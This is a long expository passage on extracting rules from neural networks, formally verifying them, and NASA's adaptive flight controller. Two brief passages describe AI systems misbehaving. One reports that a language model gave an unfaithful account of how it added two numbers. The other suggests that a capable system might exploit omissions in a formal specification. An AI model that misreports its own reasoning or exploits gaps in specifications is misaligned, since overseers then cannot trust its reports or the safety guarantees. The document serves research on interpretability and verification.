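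A similar calculation works for TREPAN if each task has two classes. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of test cases, but the tree was only 3.0 points less accurate. The tree was therefore right and the network wrong in about 5.7% of cases. Since the network was wrong in 9.4%, the tree reproduced only about 40% of its errors. On heart disease, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduced about 90% of the network's errors. The share of errors reproduced evidently varies a great deal, and an assessor would want it as a separate figure.

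### How hard extraction is

The methods of the early 1990s relied on shortcuts, and Mostafa Golea showed in 1996 that a cleverer algorithm was unlikely to make them unnecessary. According to Diederich's summary of the results, finding the shortest set of ordinary if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows explosively with the size of the network. Finding the best M-of-N rule is hard even for a network with a single layer. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), which Golea co-wrote with the team from the 1995 classification, called for a consistent theory to replace a "disparate collection of empirical results".

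Checking a rule that somebody has already found is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved this for modern networks, whose units output zero when their sum is negative and otherwise output the sum unchanged. The proof converts a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Wurm gives each clause a unit that reaches 1 only if the clause is satisfied. With *q* clauses, the output unit adds up these values and subtracts *q* − 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check every rule would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that in half a century of trying.

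Checking a rule is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a wrong rule, and a computer can confirm a counterexample quickly, but showing that none exists is slow. Thrun's method produced provably correct rules in the 1990s, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could check M-of-N rules. Wurm overlooks Thrun's work in stating that nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules.

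These results concern the worst case. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. The promoter network could receive 4⁵⁷ different DNA sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁴, so it can only be tested on a sample. TREPAN explicitly relied on sampling. It stopped splitting a branch once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there had the same class, which takes about 60 samples, all of the same class. A tree built this way can give a fair general picture of a network, but it cannot show that the network never does something.

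### Explain afterwards, or build a readable model

If extracted rules are unfaithful or unreadable, an engineer might do better to avoid the network. This choice was already familiar in the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* described both rule extraction and methods that learn simple, readable networks directly.

In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation that always agreed with a model could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the people relying on it cannot tell which. Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about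 as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

TREPAN's results seem to count against the second claim, since C4.5 was 13.5 points less accurate than the networks on heart disease, but C4.5 is only one readable method. Craven and Shavlik also chose the number of hidden units for each network from 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40, and a network with no hidden units is a single weighted sum that a doctor could read directly. So some of the networks' advantage over trees may not have needed a black box. Readable models have also exposed dangerous errors, such as a rule about asthma in a study of pneumonia patients.

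The first claim is sound, but extraction is still useful. A developer can train a network, extract a tree from it, and then use the tree and discard the network. On heart disease, this gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for C4.5. The tree's fidelity to the network no longer mattered because the network was not being used.

Rudin's argument is weakest for images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing even if it were accurate. But the usual explanations of image classifiers can also be uninformative. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) shows two nearly identical heat maps of the regions that mattered to a bird classifier. Both pick out the bird, but one prediction is right and the other confuses two species of grebe. Before Rudin's paper came out, Zachary Lipton had also argued in *The Mythos of Model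 Interpretability* that a very long list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to understand than a small network.

Some researchers now design networks so that rules can be extracted from them exactly. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues start from a type of network originally designed for formal verification and extract a complete set of rules that reproduces it. This removes the problem of fidelity, but a large network may still produce more rules than anyone can follow.

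### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers don't expect to turn a large language model, with its billions of weights, into a list of rules. But in much current work on interpretability, the study of how trained models reach their outputs, they still replace a network with something simpler and test whether the replacement is faithful, as in rule extraction.

Single units in large models usually respond to several unrelated things, so translating them one by one does not work. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a substitute for part of a language model. The substitute has a very large number of "features", but only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers described the method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (both 2025). The best substitute for one model chose the same next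 word as the original about half the time. To study a particular text, the researchers added correction terms that make the two agree exactly on that text, but the corrections are themselves unexplained. They estimated that the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the texts they tried.

They also had a test that was not possible with TREPAN. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answered "Austin", and the researchers found that features for Texas were active at an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". TREPAN's fidelity score measures only whether a tree and a network give the same answers, which they may do for different reasons. Changing an internal step and predicting the effect gives evidence about how the model reaches its answer.

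The work is relevant to the old wish for a program that explains itself, because chatbots readily describe their own reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the model had actually used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. Unlike an expert system's list of applied rules, which recorded what the program had done, a language model's explanation is more text from the same process, so its fidelity needs to be tested separately.

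Researchers have also returned to the idea of building in readability. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Duch describes how Masumi Ishikawa trained networks in 1996 with two terms added to the usual error. One steadily shrinks small weights until only a skeleton of connections remains. The other is proportional to the sum of min(*h*, 1 − *h*) over the hidden units, where *h* is a unit's output, and it pushes each unit towards fully on or fully off. The resulting network can be read like a set of logical rules. OpenAI researchers pursued a similar aim in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training small language models in which nearly all weights are zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they could isolate a circuit small enough to follow by hand. However, such models need far more computing power than ordinary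 ones of the same ability.

Little of this seems to descend directly from rule extraction. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) review the programme that produced the M-of-N method. They concede that it never had the lasting impact of other research of its time and that many current researchers may not know of it. They see rule extraction as closely related to explainable AI. The 1995 survey is still cited, including in recent work that combines networks with logic, and its publisher's page lists 966 citations. People who study the insides of language models more often trace their approach to research on image networks in the late 2010s.

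The closest forerunners of today's interpretability researchers, in the 1980s and early 1990s, were people who looked at hidden units. Baron's survey describes how Rumelhart and colleagues read the weights of their family-relationships network and found one unit that represented nationality, another for generation and a third for the branch of the family. Bochereau and Bourgine did the same with a network that had learned to make the opening bid in bridge. Four hidden units each specialised in one suit, and another tracked the strength of the hand in points. Baron complained that such findings applied only to the network being studied, which was why researchers turned to general methods of extracting rules. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related judgement in late 2025, when it announced that it was moving away from complete reverse engineering and would judge methods by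 whether they helped with particular tasks.

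## Proving what a network can output

Testing has the same limit as TREPAN's sampling, because each test checks only one input. After a million tests of the reactor network, an assessor knows its output for a million combinations of temperature and pressure, but nothing for certain about the combinations in between. A proof shows that for every input *x* in a whole region, the output *f*(*x*) has some property, such as staying below a limit. Programs that look for such proofs usually search the region for an input that violates the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The property is disproved if the program finds such an input, and proved if it shows that none exists.

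### Narrowing ranges until a violation is impossible

Thrun worked this way in 1994 with validity interval analysis, the method behind the provably correct rules mentioned above. It gives each unit a range, from the lowest to the highest value the unit could have. To prove a rule, it assumes that the rule fails, so that the inputs meet the rule's condition but the output is on the wrong side of its threshold. It then narrows the ranges by working forward to find which values in the next layer are still possible, and backward to remove values in the earlier layer that could not lead to the ranges in the later one. Both steps use linear programming, a standard way of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear limits. The S-shaped curve isn't linear, but it always rises, so the method can convert a range through the curve in either direction by converting its two ends.

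The reactor network from the worked example is small enough to analyze by hand. Before its training step, unit A's sum was 0.5 × temperature + pressure, unit B's sum was pressure − temperature, and the output unit's sum was A − B. Suppose the alarm sounds when the output is above 0.5, which happens when A is larger than B. We want to prove that the alarm sounds whenever the scaled temperature is between 0.5 and 1, at any pressure from 0 to 1.

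1. Assume that the rule fails for some input, so A is no larger than B.
2. Going forward, A's sum lies between 0.25 and 1.5, so A lies between 0.56 and 0.82. B's sum lies between −1 and 0.5, so B lies between 0.27 and 0.62. The two ranges overlap, and a failure still looks possible.
3. Going backward, A can only be as small as B if A is at most 0.62 and B is at least 0.56. A's sum is then at most 0.5 and B's sum at least 0.25.
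4. For B's sum to reach 0.25, the pressure must exceed the temperature by 0.25, so it must be at least 0.75.
5. With a temperature of at least 0.5 and a pressure of at least 0.75, A's sum is at least 1.0. Step 3 requires it to be at most 0.5, so no such input exists.

This proves the rule for infinitely many inputs. A person can see the same thing directly, because A's sum always exceeds B's by 1.5 times the temperature, but the procedure doesn't depend on noticing this. It can be slow, though. If the rule covers all temperatures from 0.01 upwards, the ranges shrink only slightly each round and the contradiction takes about 33 rounds to appear.

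If the ranges stop shrinking before a contradiction appears, the rule is unproven but may still be true. Thrun explained that this happens because the method treats each layer of weights separately. Suppose that three hidden units compute *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ (leaving out the curve), and that the output adds the first two and subtracts twice the third. The output is then always 0. But if both inputs run from −1 to 1, the units' separate ranges would allow any output from −6 to 6. Assuming an output of 1 or more does not narrow any unit's range, because the other two units can always make up the difference. The method therefore cannot rule out such an output, since the separate ranges do not capture how the three units' values depend on each other.

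### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used an industrial robot arm mounted on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the arm's tip into the table and damage the robot. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to calculate the tip's position from the joint angles. He counted a combination as safe if the tip was no lower than the table.

To find rules, Thrun picked a random combination of angles, which amounts to a rule covering a single point. The program then widened the permitted range of each angle a little at a time, keeping each change only if validity interval analysis could prove the wider rule. From one starting point, the program reached the rule that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at or below 90.5° and the third at or below 27.3°. Eight of the ten original limits were no longer needed, and the rule covered 17.1% of all combinations.

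Most rules covered far less. Thrun wrote that about 11 rules were enough, on average, to cover more than half of the combinations, but the figures published with that statement show 30.2% coverage for the first 10 rules and 47.8% for the first 100. Even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. The rules missed the combinations with the tip close to the table, where an operator would most want an answer. Adding more rules would raise coverage only slowly, because each rule describes a box, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved edge.

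The proofs also apply only to the network, not to the arm. If the network places the tip a centimetre too high in some corner of the workspace, a position can be proved safe even though the arm would collide there. Thrun described the network as considerably accurate, but the proofs were meant to provide stronger evidence than accuracy on examples.

Thrun also noted that each proof takes many runs of linear programming, that the search for rules can be very slow, and that the rules can only have simple linear conditions. He doubted that anyone would ever turn arbitrary networks into short and accurate rules, writing that "Neural networks are their own best description". This is a serious objection to rule extraction but a much weaker one to proof. An engineer who wants to know whether a valve can close above a certain pressure doesn't need a description of everything else the network does.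 Later researchers mostly pursued single questions of this kind.

### Guarantees between test points

Aircraft engineers found a narrower use for proof. Aircraft software often relies on lookup tables, for example to convert the position of the fuel surface in a tank into a quantity of fuel. Tables with several inputs become very large, and a small network can replace one. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, showed how to check such a replacement with a finite number of tests. The method needs a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit *K* on how fast the output can change:

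|*f*(*v*) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ *K* × (distance between *v* and *z*).

Suppose a network outputs 500 kg of fuel when the aircraft is tilted by 2° and 504 kg at 3°, and *K* is 10 kg per degree. Between those two angles, the output must stay within 5 kg of their 502 kg average, so between 497 kg and 507 kg. The same argument applies to the difference between the network and the table. With the same *K* for that difference, a grid spaced 0.2° apart limits the extra error between test points to 1 kg.

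The constant comes from the weights. Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives several formulas for a network with one hidden layer, and a simple one is

*K* = *s* × √(sum of squared output weights) × √(sum of squared hidden weights),

where *s* is the steepest slope of the curve, 0.25 for the S-shape used here. For the sum that enters the reactor network's output unit, this gives 0.25 × 1.41 × 1.80 = 0.64. The steepest slope that actually occurs is 0.375, so the formula is 1.7 times too cautious. With two inputs, that means about three times as many test points as necessary. The patent reduces this waste by also using the slopes at the test points and a limit on how fast the slopes change.

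The main weakness of the procedure, which Zakrzewski called "not particularly elegant", is the number of tests it requires. A grid with *N* points along each of *n* inputs has *N*ⁿ points. The times below assume 100 points per input and a million tests a second.

| Inputs | Test points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

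Three inputs are enough to describe the fuel surface, so the method suited fuel gauges well. The grid for ALVINN's 960 inputs would have 10¹⁹²⁰ points.

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the approach to networks built from polynomials, which were to replace lookup tables in flight control. Their methods formed the basis of a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then assessing for use in verifying such networks. Zakrzewski's case to regulators was that training may be unpredictable, but a fixed network is an ordinary mathematical function, so certifying it should be no harder than certifying the table it replaces. (The argument does not extend to a network that goes on learning in flight, since every change to the weights would invalidate the bound.)

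The patent also covers a network that estimates the fuel directly from noisy sensors. Zakrzewski noted that because the tests compare this network with a computer simulation of the tank, the guarantee is only as good as the simulation. If the simulated tank has the wrong shape, the gauge is wrong even though the proof is correct.

### What there is to prove

All of this depends on having something definite to prove. Morgan and Austin, who had complained in 1995 that networks lacked rigid specifications, were not convinced that having one would make proof easier than for ordinary software. They found the idea "tempting to believe" because a network has a simpler structure than a program and suitable statistical methods were available. But a network can't be divided into useful parts and checked one part at a time, as a large program can. People also tend to use networks for problems whose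 solutions are hard to define formally, so they expected that fuller testing might have to replace proof.

When a network replaces a lookup table, a rigid specification takes one sentence: for every input within the limits, the network's output is within 1 kg of the table's. The network is there to save space, so the usual objection that anyone who could write a full specification would not need a network does not apply.

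ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a harder case. *Verification* (Wong, 2022) reports that it too began as a giant lookup table, which networks later replaced. Its engineers wrote down some properties that any acceptable version must have. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. This specification is partial because it rules out one dangerous answer without specifying which way to turn.

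Nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove a substitute called robustness, which requires that small changes to an image *x̂* cause only small changes in the output:

if ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ ≤ *ε*, then ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)‖ ≤ *δ*.

Robustness is worth having because changes too small for people to see can alter a classifier's answer. But a network that never reports a pedestrian also satisfies the robustness formula, and the formula applies only near particular images. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is no mathematical definition of the images a camera will encounter, so specifications approximate them with small regions around the training images. A photograph of the same street taken a second later will normally lie outside all of these regions. Morgan and Austin were right to worry about ill-defined problems, and this one remains ill-defined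 after thirty years of better algorithms.

Once a specification existed, proof was in one respect easier for a neural network than for a program with loops. Such a program may run forever, and no general method can decide every question about programs of this kind. A fixed multilayer network finishes after a known number of steps, so a verifier with unlimited time can always reach an answer. But the time required can be impractical. Each unit in most modern networks has two modes, outputting either zero or its sum, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of modes.

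### From Reluplex to networks with millions of weights

The modern field largely dates from Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which Thrun had also used, to units with two modes, and is designed to split a problem into cases only where necessary. Its designers also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, the counterpart of Wurm's result on checking rules. They tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units and five inputs each. Some of the original proofs took days and others never finished. By 2026 the organisers of an annual competition allowed less than two minutes for each proof.

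Today's leading verifiers address the limit Thrun described in his ranges by bounding each unit from above and below with weighted sums of the network's original inputs, so contributions that cancel continue to cancel in later layers. In the example with three hidden units, such bounds show at once that the output is 0. A unit with two modes needs an approximation. If its sum lies between −1 and 3, the verifier can bound its output from above by 0.75 × (sum + 1). If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, for example by taking positive and negative sums separately, and tries again. Thrun had described a similar search that split the range of inputs. Graphics chips now process thousands of these smaller problems at the same time.

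Losing track of the cancellation makes the bounds much worse in deep networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the better bounds with plain ranges. This shifted the final bounds by less than 6 in a four-layer network, but by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck finished close behind. Two researchers built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write the program.

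The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights and classified photographs. Its size alone is a poor measure of progress, because the questions about it ranged from changing a single pixel, which is a small problem even in a large network, to slightly changing all 150,528 values in the image. One set of questions concerned image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers are hard to verify, so the people who set these questions used two very small ones, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights.

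Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers whose developers trained them to make proof easier. On small photographs in ten categories, one classifier was right 83.5% of the time. For 66.0% of photographs, a verifier could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every brightness value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. With changes of up to 8, a network of the same design was right 57.2% of the time and provably so for 35.5% of photographs. People would hardly notice many of these changes, so the guarantee is small for the accuracy lost.

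The verifiers make mistakes too. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from the last-placed tool, which had a late bug. These counts include only the errors that were found. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a false report of a proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some questions whose answers they already know or for which they have hidden a counterexample. In the longer term, they want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

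Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore cannot rule out faults in the software that actually runs. Its test problems include this rounding and cover networks of up to about 170,000 weights.

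### Language models and guaranteed safety

The grid problem also arises for language models, in a different form. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model from outside must, in the worst case, try them all. Zakrzewski's remedy does not carry over well. A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of small numerical changes, but inserting "not" into a sentence is a small change that ought to have a large effect. Multiplying the limits for each layer also gives a very loose limit for the whole model, and enforcing a tight one would make a transformer less selective about which earlier words it uses.

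Interpretability researchers often replace parts of a model with substitutes that are easier to read. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds on how far these substitutes can depart from the original parts when words are swapped for synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, training the substitute with the proof in mind tightened the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the substitute's 20 most active features were certain to remain in the top 20. They handled each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. That seems plausible for some narrow properties, but proving that a model is robust to synonyms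 would fall far short of guaranteeing that its advice is sound.

Another option is to prove things about what a large model produces instead of about the model itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues call for a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system acts, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. For instance, an AI could write the control program for a reactor, together with a proof that the valve never closes above a certain pressure. A small conventional program would then check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI or understand its weights.

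Methods for writing and checking such proofs have advanced quickly. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues reported in *A benchmark for vericoding* that general-purpose models could write code that provably met a formal specification in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the best models crossed a threshold in formal proof soon afterwards. Language models suit this work because a proof checker rejects their mistakes, which therefore waste only computing time.

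The main objections are the ones that applied to the fuel gauge and the pedestrian. A proof about a simulated reactor holds for the real one only as far as the simulation is accurate, and a plant is much easier to simulate than a city full of people who react to what the system does. The specification can also omit something, as the brake controller's omitted ice, and a capable system that searches hard for a solution may be more likely than a human engineer to find one that exploits the omission. Supporters can fairly answer that partial guarantees still rule out particular disasters, as they do for ACAS Xu, and that some important systems have clear limits. One set of questions in the 2026 competition is about whether a network's plan for a power grid overloads any line or lets a voltage leave its permitted range. Engineers already have equations for both, but there are none for whether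 an answer to a medical question will harm the person who reads it.

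## Learning while in use: NASA's adaptive flight control

A proof about a network, such as Zakrzewski's bound for fuel gauges, holds only while the weights stay the same. In the late 1990s NASA began developing a flight controller whose network would keep learning in the air, changing its weights so that a pilot could control an aircraft after damage nobody had planned for.

### Why a damaged aircraft needs a new model

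A modern flight computer can contain a simplified model of its aircraft. In the design that NASA tested most, the pilot's stick movement sets a desired rotation, and the computer works backwards through the model to find the control surface positions that should produce it. Suppose that in the model, each degree of tail movement gives a pitching acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared. To get an acceleration of 10, the computer moves the tail by 5 degrees. If one half of the tail has jammed, the acceleration is only 5, and the aircraft also starts to roll because the working half pushes on one side.

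Ordinary feedback makes up part of the shortfall by measuring the error and adding to the command. This lets a well-designed controller tolerate fairly large, but not unlimited, errors in its model. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes the loss of a B-1A bomber in 1984. The crew changed the angle of the wings without moving fuel to match, and the aircraft became less stable than its control system could handle.

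Engineers could handle foreseeable changes with a simpler, older method called gain scheduling. They work out good controller settings in advance for each speed, altitude and configuration, and the computer switches between them. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues warned that people sometimes propose learning where gain scheduling would work better. They recommended learning for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. A damaged aircraft is one such system, because damage takes too many forms to list.

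### How continued learning can go wrong

Neural networks are bad at retaining what they have learned when they are then trained on something new. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network by backpropagation on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 that involve a 2. It learned these easily, but after a single pass through the new facts it could no longer answer the old ones properly. People who learn a second list of items also forget some of the first, but much less abruptly.

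This happens because different facts share the same weights. Suppose a controller adds a correction of *w*₁ + *w*₂*c*, where *c* is 1 in cruise and 0 during landing. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, the correction is 0 in cruise and 1 during landing, and both are right. Damage to the aircraft then changes the right cruise correction to 1. Training only on cruise data moves both weights by the same amount, to 1.5 and −0.5, because both contribute equally to the error. The cruise correction is now right, but the landing correction has risen to 1.5, although the right value is still 1.

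When an aircraft is damaged, its flight controller needs to forget some of what it learned about flying the undamaged aircraft. Jacklin and colleagues concentrated on whether learning settles, and whether it does so in time. The network has to learn something useful within seconds, but large learning steps can make the controller overcorrect repeatedly until its commands swing wildly. The result also depends on the network's starting weights, which engineers cannot guarantee because a pilot may have to restart the system in mid-air.

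Good control can make the network's learning worse. Once the aircraft flies well, the commands hardly vary, and most of the variation left in the measurements is sensor noise. A network that keeps learning then fits the noise and may lose what it had learned. Engineers can pause the learning then, or disturb the controls slightly to produce informative data, but Jacklin and colleagues considered such fixes very difficult to verify.

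### From Jorgensen's work to the F-15

In 1997 Charles Jorgensen of NASA's Ames Research Center described a neural flight controller that would learn as it flew. NASA scheduled a demonstration of an Ames controller on a modified F-15 fighter. Broderick (1997) proposed a way to evaluate the controller before flight in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, arguing that engineers create neural networks so differently from conventional software that NASA needed a new framework for checking them. The work became the Intelligent Flight Control System programme.

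The programme's first design combined a fixed network with one that learned online. The fixed network stored the aerodynamic coefficients of the healthy aircraft, such as how strongly its nose pitches when it meets the air at a steeper angle. Another program estimated the coefficients from measurements in flight. The online-learning network, called a dynamic cell structure, received both sets of figures. Mackall and colleagues describe this type of network as keeping a set of points, each representing a region of the data, and outputting the point closest to the current input. Learning moves the closest point and its neighbours slightly towards each new input, strengthens links between points that are active together, and removes links that are no longer used. According to Bosworth's slides *F-15 IFCS*, the controller then recalculated its settings from the updated coefficients.

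The second design did not try to work out what had happened to the aircraft. It compared the actual rotation with the one the pilot should be getting, and learned from the difference. A conventional feedback controller acted on this error *e* in three ways,

*U*<sub>feedback</sub> = *K*<sub>i</sub> ∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>p</sub> *e* + *K*<sub>d</sub> d*e*/d*t*,

responding to its accumulated total, its present size and its rate of change. The network added a further correction. It was a "sigma-pi" network, a type that multiplies inputs together and adds up the products. NASA left out the multiplication to keep the number of weights small, so that the output was simply

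*U*<sub>network</sub> = *W*₁*B*₁ + *W*₂*B*₂ + …,

where each *B* is an input, such as the pitch command or the angle of attack, and each *W* is its weight. There were seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. With no hidden units, this was closer to a panel of 23 self-adjusting knobs than to a multilayer perceptron. Some of the knobs strengthened or weakened the existing feedback, and others linked pitch to roll, which a jammed tail surface makes necessary.

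The weights changed 80 times a second according to the rule

d*W*/d*t* = −*G* (*Z B* + *L* |*Z*| *W*).

- *Z* is the learning signal. Like the feedback command, it combines the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
- *Z B* makes a weight change when an error occurs while its input is active. The sign is negative because the controller subtracts the network's output.
- *G* is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning.
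- *L* |*Z*| *W* pulls the weight back towards zero, more strongly when the weight or the error is large. *L* sets the strength of this pull.

With *G* = 2, *L* = 0.5, a steady error signal of 0.5 and an input of 1, a weight that starts at zero moves to −0.0125 in one step and reaches about −0.79 after a second. It never passes −2, because the two terms in the bracket cancel there. A larger *L* would stop the weight closer to zero, but the network could then compensate for less damage.

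### Keeping the network within limits

NASA added safeguards to this rule. Dead zones switched learning off for small errors, so that the network would not adapt to a healthy aircraft. Engineers flew a simulated healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres and set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw. They also put upper and lower limits on each weight.

The network ran on an experimental computer with no backup. The main flight computers, which had fourfold redundancy, checked its commands and could switch it off. If the aircraft left an approved range of speeds, heights, angles and accelerations, they returned it to its conventional controller. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) found in simulation that the network could be switched off too late. When they made it command a sudden,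 sustained pitch upwards, the main computers disengaged it at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. For a similar fault in roll, they never disengaged the network.

They therefore added a "floating limiter", which sets a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move, while the window itself moves slowly to stay centred on the command. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it down and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll, the network disengages. In the same simulated fault, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. The limiter works whatever the reason for the bad command, so it does not depend on understanding the network.

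This approach depended on knowing about the failure, however. A window that moves slowly enough to be safe in normal flight would block the large correction that a damaged aircraft needs. Larson and colleagues let the pitch window drift by only 1 degree per second squared each second before a failure. After the tail surface jammed in its normal position, they raised this limit to 50 for three seconds and then to 90. They could choose these values because the crew selected each simulated failure in the cockpit. The type and size of real damage would not be known in advance, so a working system would also need a reliable way to detect it.

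### What a Lyapunov proof shows

NASA also had a mathematical proof that the tracking errors and the weights would stay within bounds. This kind of proof, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, resembles an argument about energy. We know that a marble that keeps losing energy in a bowl must end up at the bottom, even without calculating its path. For a controller, an engineer defines a quantity *V* that is zero when everything is right and positive otherwise, then shows that *V* keeps falling.

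The argument is short for a single weight. Let *e* be the tracking error, *x* the input, and *w* the difference between the current weight and the one that would exactly compensate for the damage. Ordinary feedback shrinks the error at a rate *k*, while the wrong weight adds to it, and the weight learns at a rate *g*:

d*e*/d*t* = −*ke* + *wx*  and  d*w*/d*t* = −*gex*.

Choose *V* = *e*²/2 + *w*²/(2*g*). Its rate of change is

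*e*(−*ke* + *wx*) − *wex* = −*ke*².

The engineer chose the learning rule so that the terms containing *w* cancel. *V* therefore falls whenever there is an error, however wrong the weight is. But *V* stops falling when the error reaches zero, even if *w* has not, so the proof does not show that the network learns the right weights.

The guarantee also gets weaker for a more realistic aircraft. If turbulence, or damage that the inputs cannot describe, pushes on the error with a strength of up to *D*, then *V* is certain to fall only while the error is larger than *D*/*k*. Below that level the weights could drift, so the update law has to pull them towards zero. The theory then guarantees only that the errors end up within some bound. Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that it gives neither the size of the bound nor the time the errors take to reach it.

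The cancellation also requires the same *e* and *x* to appear in both equations at the same moment, but on the F-15, the network's commands took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds to reach the flight computer. The simple proof leaves out the limits on how far a control surface can move, and the pilot, who reacts to the aircraft and changes the inputs. Even if every assumption held, the proof would allow an oscillation of constant size, because such an oscillation is bounded, and this could make the aircraft too unsteady to land.

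### Flying with a simulated loss of stability

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) dates the first flight tests of the second design to early 2006. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes how two test pilots flew in formation beside another aircraft in level flight and kept a gun sight on an aircraft through a 3 g turn. They did this with no failure, then with a simulated failure, and then with the simulated failure and the network switched on. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent, 3 or below is satisfactory and 10 means loss of control. With no failure, switching on the network did not make the aircraft harder to fly.

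The first type of failure made the aircraft less stable. The F-15 had canards, small extra wings in front of the main ones, and these had to move with the angle of attack to keep it stable. The flight computer could multiply this movement by a number below 1, and a negative number turned the canards the wrong way. At a multiplier of −0.5, both pilots found precise formation flying easier with the network on, and their ratings improved from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 2. But in the 3 g turn, one of them found sideways control slightly worse. The failure was also milder than the simulation had predicted, which left little for the network to correct.

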